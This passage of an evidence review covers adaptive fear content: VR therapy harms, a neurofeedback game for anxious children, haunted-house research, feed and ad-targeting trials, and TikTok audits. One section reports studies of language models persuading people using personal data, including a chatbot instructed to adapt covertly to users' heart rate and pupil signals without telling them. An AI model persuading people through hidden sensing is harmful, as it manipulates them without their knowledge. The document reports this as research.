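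Conventional treatment is a harder test for virtual reality therapy. *Cognitive behavioural therapy in virtual reality treatments across mental health conditions* reviewed 34 studies, of which 31 found virtual reality equal to or better than conventional treatment. The three that favoured conventional treatment included a trial of 162 people with combat-related post-traumatic stress.

Some patients can get worse even when the average result is good. Fernández-Álvarez, Rozental and colleagues (2018), in *Deterioration rates in Virtual Reality Therapy*, looked for such patients by collecting individual patient records. They found 36 eligible studies and obtained 15 datasets, covering 810 people with anxiety disorders.

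| Group | Patients who got worse | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 14 | 4.0% |
| Other active treatment | 8 | 2.8% |
| Waiting list | 27 | 15% |

Anxiety often gets worse without treatment, and it did so nearly four times as often among people on the waiting list as in the virtual reality group, so the treatment can't be assumed to have caused all 14 cases in that group. The difference between 4.0% and 2.8% is small enough to be due to chance. These figures are reassuring about exposure as a treatment, but it may still have harmed a few of the 14 who would otherwise have been fine. Results in the datasets that the team did not obtain could also have been worse.

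Dropout makes the deterioration rate uncertain. *A meta-analytic examination of attrition in virtual reality exposure therapy* (2019) found that 16% of 1,057 participants in 46 studies left early, about the same rate as in real-life exposure therapy. *Effectiveness and User Experience of Virtual Reality for Social Anxiety Disorder* lists motion sickness, eyesight problems and failure to feel immersed as reasons for leaving. Other people may leave because they find the sessions unbearable. If a quarter of the dropouts had got worse without being counted, the true deterioration rate would be about 8% instead of 4%.

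### MindLight, a scary game for anxious children

*MindLight* applies the relax-to-win rule to the people who seem most at risk from it. In the game, a boy with a glowing magic hat has to rescue his grandmother from evil forces in her dark mansion. The child playing wears a headset that reads brain activity, and the hat shines more brightly as the child relaxes. The player has to approach frightening things in the house and shine the light on them, and some turn out to be kittens. If the child tenses up, the house gets darker, which could in principle make the child more tense and the house darker still.

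In *A neurofeedback video game (MindLight) to prevent anxiety in children*, Schoneveld, Malmberg and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 136 children with raised anxiety to play *MindLight* or an ordinary video game. Anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups.

A later trial compared the game with cognitive behavioural therapy, the usual first choice for anxious children. Schoneveld, Lichtwarck-Aschoff and Granic (2017), in *Preventing Childhood Anxiety Disorders*, randomly assigned 174 children aged 7 to 12 to either six hours of *MindLight* or eight group sessions with psychologists. The children rated their own anxiety on a scale from 0 to 3.

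| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MindLight* | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The researchers had decided in advance to count a difference of less than 0.16 as equivalence, and the overall ratings by children, mothers and fathers all met that standard.

In *Effects of the video game 'Mindlight' on anxiety of children*, Wijnhoven, Creemers and colleagues (2020) tested *MindLight* on 109 autistic children, with a commercial puzzle game as the control. The children's own anxiety ratings fell equally in both groups. Their parents reported a larger fall with *MindLight*, which could reflect the parents' hopes if they knew which game their child was playing.

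None of these trials shows that the biofeedback helped. Children who played an ordinary game reported as much improvement, and none of the trials included a group that received no intervention. The two trials by Schoneveld's team also selected children for high anxiety scores, and scores selected for being high tend to fall on their own.

The trials are more useful as evidence about harm. Children who were already anxious played a frightening game that got darker when they were tense, and on average they were less anxious six months later. The children in the 2017 trial played in supervised groups for one hour a week, so the result is weak evidence about a child who plays a similar game alone every night.

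### Fear that people seek out

Researchers at Aarhus University's Recreational Fear Lab study people who pay to be frightened. In AngloFiles (2023), the lab defines recreational fear as voluntarily seeking out activities that provoke negative emotions in the expectation of pleasure.

In *Playing With Fear* (2020), Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues put heart-rate monitors on 110 visitors to a haunted house, filmed them at the scariest points and asked about their fear and enjoyment. Enjoyment was highest at moderate fear and lower on either side, forming an inverted U. Large swings in heart rate were associated with more fear, and smaller fluctuations had their own inverted-U relationship with enjoyment.

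Suppose, for illustration, that a player's enjoyment is 4F − 0.4F², where F is her fear from 0 to 10. Enjoyment peaks at 10 when F is 5, and it is 6.4 when F is either 2 or 8. An adaptive game that collected only her enjoyment ratings would get the same rating whether she was bored or overwhelmed. It would have to change the fear slightly and collect another rating to determine whether to raise or lower it. A game that maximized fear would raise it to 10, where her enjoyment would be zero.

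According to Aarhus University's *Recreational Fear 101*, each person has their own sweet spot for fear, and 32% of the people in one study liked horror only in certain contexts, such as with friends they trusted. A game that learns a player's sweet spot while she plays with friends could badly misjudge it when she plays alone.

It is also unclear why enjoyment falls at high levels of fear. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, asks whether people become overwhelmed, stop recognising that they are safe or simply dislike the physical feelings. The study included only people who had chosen to visit a haunted house, and it did not assign them to different levels of fear, so those who were already having a bad time may have been easier to frighten.

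Later work suggests that enjoying fear is normal and may have benefits. Business Report (2025) describes a study in which 93% of children enjoyed at least one scary activity. Dolan (2026), in *The benefits of frightening activities depend on what you do afterward*, reports that people tend to feel closer after a shared fright.

The claims about physical health are weaker. The lab's researchers suggest that a good scare might help regulate inflammation, but according to Free Malaysia Today's *Could recreational fear have therapeutic benefits?* (2024), they also stress the limits of their methods. They followed visitors over time instead of randomly assigning some to stay at home. If a visitor's inflammation came from a cold, it would have gone down anyway.

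Much of the evidence on lasting fright comes from surveys that ask students to recall a film or programme that badly scared them, often in childhood. Many remember losing sleep or avoiding something afterwards, such as swimming in the sea after a film about sharks. These surveys show that a single film can have lasting effects, but they are a poor measure of how often this happens. A student who has seen 200 frightening films and lost sleep over one would count as affected, although the rate per film is half a percent. People also forget bad nights and misremember what caused them. *Playing With Fear* doesn't fill this gap, because the level of fear that a visitor enjoys most in a haunted house could still disrupt her sleep.

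### What the benign cases share

| | Exposure therapy | *MindLight* trials | Haunted house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Less fear in daily life | Less anxiety in daily life | An enjoyable evening |
| Dose | Planned sessions | Weekly one-hour sessions | One visit |
| Consent | From the patient | From parents | By buying a ticket |
| Way out | Stop the session | Stop playing | Leave the building |
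| Supervisor | Usually a therapist | Trained adults or students | Staff |
| Later check | Usual in trials | After three months or more | Rare |

No study has removed these features one at a time, so nobody knows which of them do the most to keep people safe. A supervisor may not always be essential. Three of the trials that Chang and colleagues reviewed used software without a therapist: one for fear of heights, one for spider phobia and one that treated several phobias through a phone app. But those programs had a medical goal, a planned dose and willing patients whom researchers contacted afterwards.

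The target may matter more. Therapists use fear as a means and judge the treatment by how the patient is doing weeks later, so a session that produces the intended fear but leaves her worse off counts as a failure. The spider program aimed only for a level of fear and depended on a therapist to set goals for the patient's wellbeing. A horror game that aims only for a certain heart rate also lacks such goals, and it has no therapist to set them.

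Being able to stop a session is valuable, but it can make therapy less effective. If a patient who fears spiders gets through a session with her thumb on the stop button, she may conclude that the button kept her safe and learn less about spiders. Therapists can address this by agreeing with her in advance when she will stop. People don't need to learn anything from entertainment, so this concern doesn't justify making it harder to leave.

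### Consent to being frightened

The obvious objection to worrying about adaptive fear content is that people ask for it. A horror fan who turns the intensity to maximum wants to be terrified, and she knows how much fear she enjoys better than a designer or a regulator does. Protecting her from it would spoil her evening and insult her judgement. This seems right for most players most of the time, and the haunted-house research supports it, since fear was part of what visitors enjoyed.

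Consent affects whether a person has been wronged more than whether she is worse off. If a player freely chooses a game that gives her months of nightmares, the studio may have done nothing wrong, but the game has still harmed her, just as marathons can ruin the knees of a runner who chose to run them.

Consent also covers only what a person could reasonably expect. A visitor to a haunted house can ask friends who went last week what it was like, because they walked through much the same rooms. A player can learn much less from her friends if a game builds its scares from each player's own reactions. She may also have agreed to a level of fear without realising that the game would need increasingly strong material to maintain it.

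The person who consents can also change. Someone whose fear grows over 20 sessions may agree to each one, but she is a more frightened person by the end. If the game has also taught her to want the next scare, her request for it is partly a product of the game. Asking her during a break of a few days, when she is calm, would give a more trustworthy answer than asking with a button just after a scare.

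The argument is weakest for people who did not ask for frightening content. A woman who watches a video about heart attacks to the end may be looking for reassurance that she isn't having one. She did not seek out fear and does not expect to enjoy it, so this isn't recreational fear by the Aarhus definition, and a system that treats her attention as a request for more misinterprets it.

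## Randomised trials of feeds and personally tailored messages

A randomised trial can show whether a feed makes people anxious or only responds to anxiety they already had, which a viewing log cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or messages, so the groups are alike on average at the start. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed or message caused the difference.

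### Hidden posts on Facebook

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts by friends from users' news feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, analysed the posts that 689,003 of those users wrote. Facebook hid posts containing positive words from some users and posts containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

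Hiding positive posts cut the share of positive words in people's own posts by 0.1 percentage points and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts cut negative words by 0.07 points and raised positive ones by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 points is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The study's word counts are also an uncertain guide to feelings, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may keep good news to herself out of tact.

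Facebook did not ask these users for permission. The researchers treated the data policy that everyone accepts on joining as informed consent, and Cornell University decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal did not retract the paper, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out, though Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules. The later feed experiments described here used volunteers, which settles the ethical problem but changes who takes part.

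### What engagement ranking does to feelings

The Twitter study mentioned earlier, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two timelines for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet. The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the recent one, in standard deviations.

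| Emotion | Expressed in the tweet | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |

Readers also felt happier, by 0.12. The algorithm picked tweets that stirred every emotion the researchers measured. They had predicted more happiness and less of the other three, because they reasoned that a company keeps the rankings that bring people back. The difference in anxiety is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement timeline would make its reader more anxious than one from the recent timeline about 53% of the time.

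These are reactions to single tweets, collected in one sitting. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered live feeds instead. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension. The extension changed nothing for three days, then for a week either moved hostile political posts down the feed or added about 11 more of them a day. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed.

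Pushing hostile posts down reduced anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7. Adding them raised anger by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4. In a survey after the experiment, the differences in emotion were no longer reliable, although people's warmth toward the opposing party had still shifted by more than two degrees out of 100. The emotions may have faded quickly, or the survey may have missed them, because people had to sum up a whole week on a five-point scale, which is a less sensitive measure than a question answered while scrolling. The trial did not measure fear, and calmness, the closest emotion it measured, did not change.

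### Trials that ran for longer

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand. Moving these people to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on well-being. The margins of error on the main outcomes were around 0.1 standard deviations either way, so if well-being was measured about as precisely, the trial could have missed a small average effect.

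Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow new political accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off may therefore find no effect, even if the algorithm changed people's opinions when they first started using it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest trial. For six months around the 2024 US election, an extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five alternative rankings promoted constructive posts, posts that appeal to both sides, or reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

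Replacing part of the engagement ranking for six months did not make people measurably happier, which counts against the idea that such ranking makes the typical user miserable. The result is weaker evidence about fear, because none of the five rankings was designed to reduce frightening content, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. In another recent trial, *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, Chinese undergraduates gave up personalised feeds for 14 days. The trial measured the range of content they saw and their sense of autonomy, but not their mood.

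### Whether low mood leads to darker browsing

A harmful loop also requires the person's changed state to lead to more of the same content. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested this without a feed. In two groups of 287 and 447 people, those with more symptoms of poor mental health browsed slightly more negative web pages, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14.

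A third study randomly assigned 55 people to read two very negative web pages and 47 to read two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered people's mood, with a standardised effect of about 0.5. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. The people who had read the negative pages chose pages with an average negativity score of 0.034, compared with 0.026 for the others.

Negative content worsened mood, and people who had read it then sought out more. Mood may not fully explain this, because someone who has just read about a disaster may simply look up what happened next. The loop also appears to be weak, since the average scores of the pages the two groups chose afterwards differed by 0.008, while those of the assigned pages differed by about 0.02 or more. The 0.02 is an estimate based on the negative pages scoring at least 1.5 standard deviations above the neutral ones. People's average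 scores had a standard deviation of 0.013, and scores for single pages must vary at least that much.

In the feed model described earlier, that makes g, the share of an effect that carries over to the next round, at most about 0.4. At 0.4, a difference of 0.02 would shrink to 0.008 after one round and 0.003 after two. This is a rough estimate from 102 people who were choosing largely for themselves. Kelly and Sharot point out that a recommendation algorithm trained on past behaviour could strengthen the loop, but they did not test one.

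### Matching advertisements to personality

A separate question is whether content works better when it fits a person's psychological profile. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made this idea notorious by boasting that it used voters' psychological vulnerabilities to sway them. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a British parliamentary committee condemned targeting that plays "to the fears and the prejudices of people".

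*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known evidence that such targeting works, from Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people who liked particular pages, so the team chose pages typical of extraverts or introverts, or of people more or less open to new experiences. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than those that didn't.

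Critics objected that people were not randomly assigned to advertisements. The team chose the audiences, but within each audience Facebook's software showed each advertisement to the people it predicted would respond. Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, who click on 2% of advertisements, and other people, who click on 0.5%, whatever the wording. If keen shoppers make up 60% of the people who see the matched advertisement and 40% of those who see the mismatched one, the click rates are 1.4% and 1.1%. The matched advertisement's click rate is 27% higher, even though matching had no effect on anyone.

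The American Marketing Association's *Can you trust your ad data* (2025) describes a real advertising test in which delivery diverged in this way. The researchers conclude that such tests can predict which advertisement will do better on the same platform under the same settings, but can't support the causal conclusions that a randomised experiment can. Matz and colleagues replied to their critics that Facebook's algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. Because the same advertisement matched one audience but not another, their design rules out the explanation that one advertisement was simply better overall. But delivery could still have differed within each audience, so the true size of the matching effect remains uncertain.

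The dispute matters to anyone trying to work out whether to restrict the psychological profile or the delivery algorithm. It makes little difference to a company that only wants clicks, because the company benefits from the wording and the delivery together.

### Language models with personal data

Experiments avoid the delivery problem when researchers choose who sees each message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written iPhone advertisements, each aimed at a different personality. The advertisement written for extraverts raised the price a person would pay by $33 for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. The figure for openness was $19, which could have been due to chance.

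Results were similar in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which people debated either a human or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were about 80% higher than with a human debater. If 30% of people would have moved after debating a human, about 44% would have moved after debating GPT-4 with this information. Without it, GPT-4's lead was smaller and could have been due to chance. This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it first appears, because finding one statistically significant result and one non-significant result does not prove that the two differ.

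*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive and found that it added little. How developers trained the model and how they instructed it to argue mattered more. But the evidence is still thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, and most of the studies it covered used one-off tasks such as rating a single message.

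A strong general argument may work on nearly everyone, so personal data may add little. Fear could be different because it is more specific. A message about heart attacks may have no effect on someone who fears spiders. In the experiment by Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues, even people who reacted to spiders differed in which spiders they reacted to most strongly.

### Messages that respond to fear or arousal

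The studies of personality-matched messages described above mostly concern extraversion and openness, which reveal little about what frightens a person. Advertisers and researchers have also tailored messages to neuroticism, the tendency to worry, often by stressing safety and security. But an anxious person who likes an advertisement for a safe car has found it reassuring, which doesn't show that matching can exploit a fear. To test that, researchers would need to know what each person fears, randomly assign people threats that do or don't match their fears, and measure their later anxiety as well as their clicks.

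A small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer by using participants' physical reactions. In it, 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics they cared about. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

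Before the researchers told people about the sensing, people rated the sensing chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the one without sensing. Across conversations before and after this disclosure, people moved toward the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

That is a large effect, but it may not come from the body signals. Switching sensing off removed both the data and the instructions to adapt. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions, and people may have found it more convincing because it was more assertive. As with the *Code: Terror* experiment, a better control would keep the instructions and give the chatbot someone else's heart rate. The topics were everyday opinions, so the study provides no evidence about making a frightened person more frightened.

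Telling people that they are being targeted may not protect them much. In Wei and colleagues' study, the sensing chatbot's lead in persuasiveness ratings shrank after disclosure, but there was no clear evidence that its effect on opinions also shrank. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports the result in its title for advertisements matched to openness.

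### How an average can hide harm

Nearly all these results are averages, which can barely move even when a few people are badly affected. Suppose researchers give 10,000 people a frightening feed and another 10,000 an ordinary one. They measure anxiety on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, and the scores have a standard deviation of 5. The frightening feed has no effect on 99% of people, but it raises the other 1% from a mild score of 5 to a severe 15.

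| People given the frightening feed | Number | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 9,900 | 0 |
| Strongly affected | 100 | +10 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | +0.1 |

A rise of 0.1 points is 0.02 standard deviations, the same as the largest effect in the Facebook experiment. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, so this one would probably fail to detect it. On a platform with 100 million users, the same 1% would be a million people. If the feed also lowered the anxiety of the other 99% by 0.2 points each, mean anxiety would fall by about 0.1 points, and the trial would appear to show a small benefit.

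Counting severe cases is a better test. If 5% of people with the ordinary feed score 15 or more and the frightening feed raises that to 6%, about 8,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The Facebook experiment was far larger, but it only counted words. The later trials with volunteers were all smaller. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 responses to their final survey, and 1% of those is 37 people spread over six groups.

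Researchers can also look for effects in subgroups, but if they choose the subgroups after seeing the results, they risk mistaking chance for a real effect. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* tested a program that learned which supportive text messages to send each person and when. Overall, depression and anxiety fell no more with the program than with random messages or simple mood checks. People with mild depression did improve more with the program, but this result came from an unplanned analysis. If a treatment does nothing and researchers check 20 independent subgroups, they should expect about one to pass the usual test of significance by chance. To show that a feed harms people with health anxiety, researchers would need to specify that group before the trial and recruit enough people in it.

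### Slow loops and short trials

A slow feedback loop can also look harmless in a trial of a few weeks. Suppose a feed adds 0.02 standard deviations to a susceptible person's anxiety each week, and some of the existing effect carries over to the next week.

| Share carried over | After 7 weeks | After 26 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

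After seven weeks, the two effects differ by only 0.03, well within the margin of error in Gauthier and colleagues' trial. Yet one levels off at a small size and the other grows to five times that size. One of that trial's researchers similarly noted in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that people have used algorithmic feeds for years, but researchers can rarely observe them for more than a couple of weeks because of practical and funding limits.

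The feed trials by Piccardi, Gauthier and Stray recruited adults through survey companies, and none of them selected people for anxiety. Their results are good evidence that changing a feed's ranking for a few weeks or months has little effect on the average adult volunteer's well-being, but much weaker evidence about a 14-year-old with an eating disorder or a man who has watched videos about heart attacks every night for two years.

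Researchers can't ethically send such people frightening videos for months, but they can remove the videos for a randomly chosen group. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, removing hostile posts reduced anger by about as much as adding them increased it, so a trial of removal might give a fair estimate of the harm that frightening videos do. But it could underestimate the harm if people's fears remain after the videos are gone, as the newly followed accounts remained after X's algorithm was switched off.

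## Audits and internal studies of feeds in use

Researchers can also study a feed without exposing anyone to it. In a sock-puppet audit, they open new accounts on a live platform, have software run them according to a script, and record what the platform recommends.

Each account starts with no history, so the platform has little besides the script's activity to base recommendations on. Researchers usually give each account its own device identity to stop the platform from linking them. The script simulates an interest by lingering on some videos and skipping others, and sometimes by liking videos or following their creators. People or a language model then label the recommended videos by topic. If two groups of accounts differ in only one behaviour, any difference between their feeds must come from that behaviour or from chance. An audit can therefore provide causal evidence about how an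 app responds to behaviour, but not about how it affects people.

### Three ways to watch the same feed

For their TikTok audit, Jamie and colleagues used 30 accounts to collect 8,727 videos in the first seven days of January 2026. Each account began with one of two kinds of search and then followed one of three viewing rules, with five accounts per combination. The table gives the share of videos about mental health.

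| Viewing rule | After a search expressing distress | After a search for help |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged: watch mental health videos 25 seconds longer | 45% | 45% |
| Passive: watch every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 20% | 16% |
| Avoidant: watch all other videos 25 seconds longer | 13% | 11% |

The accounts searched only on the first day, when each watched 14 of the search results. Every day they also scrolled through 40 recommended videos. A language model used a screenshot and the accompanying text to judge whether each video was about mental health. Each judgment took about five seconds, so even the avoidant accounts spent about seven seconds on videos that a real person might swipe past in one second.

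All the accounts had similar feeds on the first day. On the second day, the share of mental health videos dropped sharply for the passive and avoidant accounts and stayed low for the rest of the week. The share for the engaged accounts climbed for several days and then levelled off.

The audit can't show why it levelled off. TikTok may deliberately mix in other topics, or it may have run short of suitable videos. The script may also have contributed, because an engaged account always watched for the same extra 25 seconds, however many of these videos it had already seen. A person who became more anxious might linger longer each day, which would raise g in the feed equation.

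For the engaged accounts, the wording of the first search affected only the mix of mental health videos. Accounts that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and accounts that had expressed distress saw the reverse. Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats the two searches as nearly the same interest. But each help-seeking account searched for help only twice, on one day, while its viewing rule applied to 280 recommended videos over the week. An account that searched for help every evening might have received a different feed.

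The paper's figures for harmful content are also inconsistent. For engaged accounts that had searched for help, it classes 18% of all videos as potentially harmful, but 43% of those in the feed. Each account saw about 294 videos, all but 14 of them in the feed, so 43% of the feed videos would be about 120 videos, or 41% of the total instead of 18%. By the lower set of figures, engaged accounts that searched for help saw a smaller share of potentially harmful videos than those that expressed distress (18% against 27%), but by the higher set, the search made no real difference.

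### How labelling errors affect the results

One person independently labelled 100 of the videos as a check. The language model had flagged every video about mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were on that topic. Across the whole audit, it flagged 25% of videos. If the check is representative, about 16% of all videos were about mental health and 9% were false alarms, so the model wrongly flagged around 11% of the videos on other topics.

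At that rate, a feed with no mental health videos would appear to contain 11%, the same share as the avoidant accounts that had searched for help. Jamie and colleagues report that avoiding such videos reduces but does not eliminate them, but many of the remaining videos could be mislabelled. The same correction would lower the engaged accounts' share from 45% to about 38%, so a large gap between engaged and avoidant accounts would remain.

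The harm labels were less accurate than the topic labels, scoring 64.5% on a measure that combines the share of flagged videos that were harmful with the share of harmful videos the model flagged. The harm category was also broad. The most common types were videos that dismiss distress with forced cheerfulness and videos that encourage self-diagnosis, while suicide and self-harm videos were slightly less common.

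Nearly every session contained at least one video labelled potentially harmful, but this is weak evidence. A labeller that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless videos would flag at least one video in 87% of sessions containing 40 harmless videos and no harmful ones.

### How fast TikTok adapts to an interest

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, used harmless topics to measure how quickly the feed adapts. In the summer of 2024, they ran 42 bots in the United States, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. Each bot watched about 3,000 videos over roughly a week. Whenever a video matched its interest, the bot liked it, rewatched it and followed the creator.

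| Interest | Average number of videos before the feed shifted | Share of videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

In five of the gaming runs, 2% to 4% of the videos were about food, so an interest in food raised the share of food videos in the feed more than tenfold.

The feeds amplified a bot's interest quickly, but only up to a point. The next video was about food 56% of the time after a food video and 50% of the time after a video on another topic, so one more food video made little difference to what came next. Even in the most strongly amplified feeds, about a third of the videos were unrelated to the bot's interest.

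As the feeds matched the bots' interests more closely, the videos in them had fewer likes. That could matter for harmful material, since fewer people would be likely to see and report it.

These results may not apply to fear. TikTok says it limits runs of videos about sadness, but it has no similar reason to limit cooking videos. The 45% in the mental health audit is lower than the shares for gaming and food, as expected if TikTok applies such a limit, but the bots in the two audits behaved too differently for a fair comparison. Baumann and colleagues also had no neutral feed for comparison, because TikTok detected and removed their bots without interests.

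### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

In its 2023 research, Amnesty International tested what TikTok recommends to accounts registered as children. Within 3 to 20 minutes, more than half of the videos were about mental health struggles, according to EDRi's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people towards harmful mental health content*.

For the 2025 follow-up, a researcher ran three accounts registered in France as 13-year-olds, watched videos about sadness or mental health twice, and skipped the rest. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the results, told Northeastern University that the researcher only watched the videos, without liking or sharing any. Within 20 minutes, nearly all the recommended videos were about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three accounts had received videos that expressed suicidal thoughts.

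The tests that replayed a viewing history on automated accounts gave lower figures, with sad and self-harm videos together never exceeding 21.4% of the recommendations. Amnesty International suggests this is because some videos in the original history had disappeared from TikTok and because a real phone may send the company more information. Another likely reason is that the automated accounts stopped reacting while the researchers collected recommendations, whereas the person running the manual accounts kept rewatching sad videos. The feed also responded less strongly to self-harm videos than to sad ones, perhaps because TikTok's moderators remove more of the self-harm videos.

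Amnesty says that TikTok answered its questions in 2025 with a list of mostly old well-being measures. TikTok later called the European Commission's similar preliminary findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as reported by Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

A newer audit concerns boys and "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of better looks, sometimes by dangerous means. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six accounts in three countries paused on and liked videos about appearance and fitness, and received 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, according to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, which ran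 the audit. After researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

The one-in-four figure is more useful than the ratio of 19, because a ratio that large can come from very small numbers, such as 19 videos compared with one. However, the one-in-four figure depends on the group's own reading of TikTok's rules.

The campaign page also highlights that one account was shown harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another was shown self-harm content within five. Such early exposure is a reason to worry about moderation, but it is weak evidence of adaptation. All three of Amnesty's manual accounts were shown sad videos in the first five minutes, before they had expressed any preference.

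Registering as a child may not protect users much from harmful content. Jamie and colleagues cite one audit in which TikTok showed such content to under-18s' accounts nearly as often as to adults' accounts, and another in which minors sometimes saw more of it than adults did.

Advocacy groups have found similar problems on Instagram. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram recommended accounts full of disturbing images of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* reports that the default protections on Instagram's Teen Accounts did not always work as Meta, Instagram's owner, had promised. These groups campaign for regulation and have an incentive to publicise their worst findings, so their tests are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does.

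### What real users see

Audits of YouTube also found that watching misinformation led to recommendations for more of it. But studies of real people's browsing records found that viewers mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites, and seldom by following a long chain of recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* examines how both findings can be true.

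That paper simulates 600 users and 600 items, and each user chooses from 20 recommendations at a time. For users who started with one far-right video and then chose at random, as a simple bot might, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. When users chose according to their own preferences, they never picked extreme items more often than they would have from the whole catalogue.

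The two kinds of study measure amplification against different baselines. Suppose sad videos make up 5% of the average feed, and one woman would choose them 30% of the time on her own. If her feed contains 25%, the platform has amplified sadness fivefold relative to the average feed, which is the audit's baseline, but reduced it relative to her own choices, which are the paper's baseline. Neither comparison measures whether the videos are good for her.

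The paradox is a fair objection to any audit whose bots accept whatever comes next. It applies less to the 2026 TikTok audit, because some of its accounts avoided mental health videos and their feeds changed accordingly. Homa Hosseinmardi, one of the audit's three researchers, also led one of the YouTube browsing studies. Results from the accounts that lingered on every mental health video still overstate what most people would see, because few people do that.

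TikTok also gives users less choice than the simulated platform does, because it plays one video at a time and a user has to see the start of each video before rejecting it. In an Amnesty-commissioned survey of 1,000 young people in France, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. Teenagers, especially when tired, also skip such videos less consistently than a bot that skips every one.

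Researchers can also test a recommender on real viewing histories without showing anyone its recommendations. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used records of the films and fan fiction people chose, with content warnings for each work. It compared how often warnings appeared in a user's history and in 100 recommendations for that user. A personalised recommender suggested works with warnings less often than users had chosen them, while a simple list of the most popular works amplified blood and gore most. This is good evidence that personalisation doesn't inevitably favour disturbing content. But the recommender was not part of a live feed that adapted to each pause, and choosing a violent film is different from lingering on a sad video.

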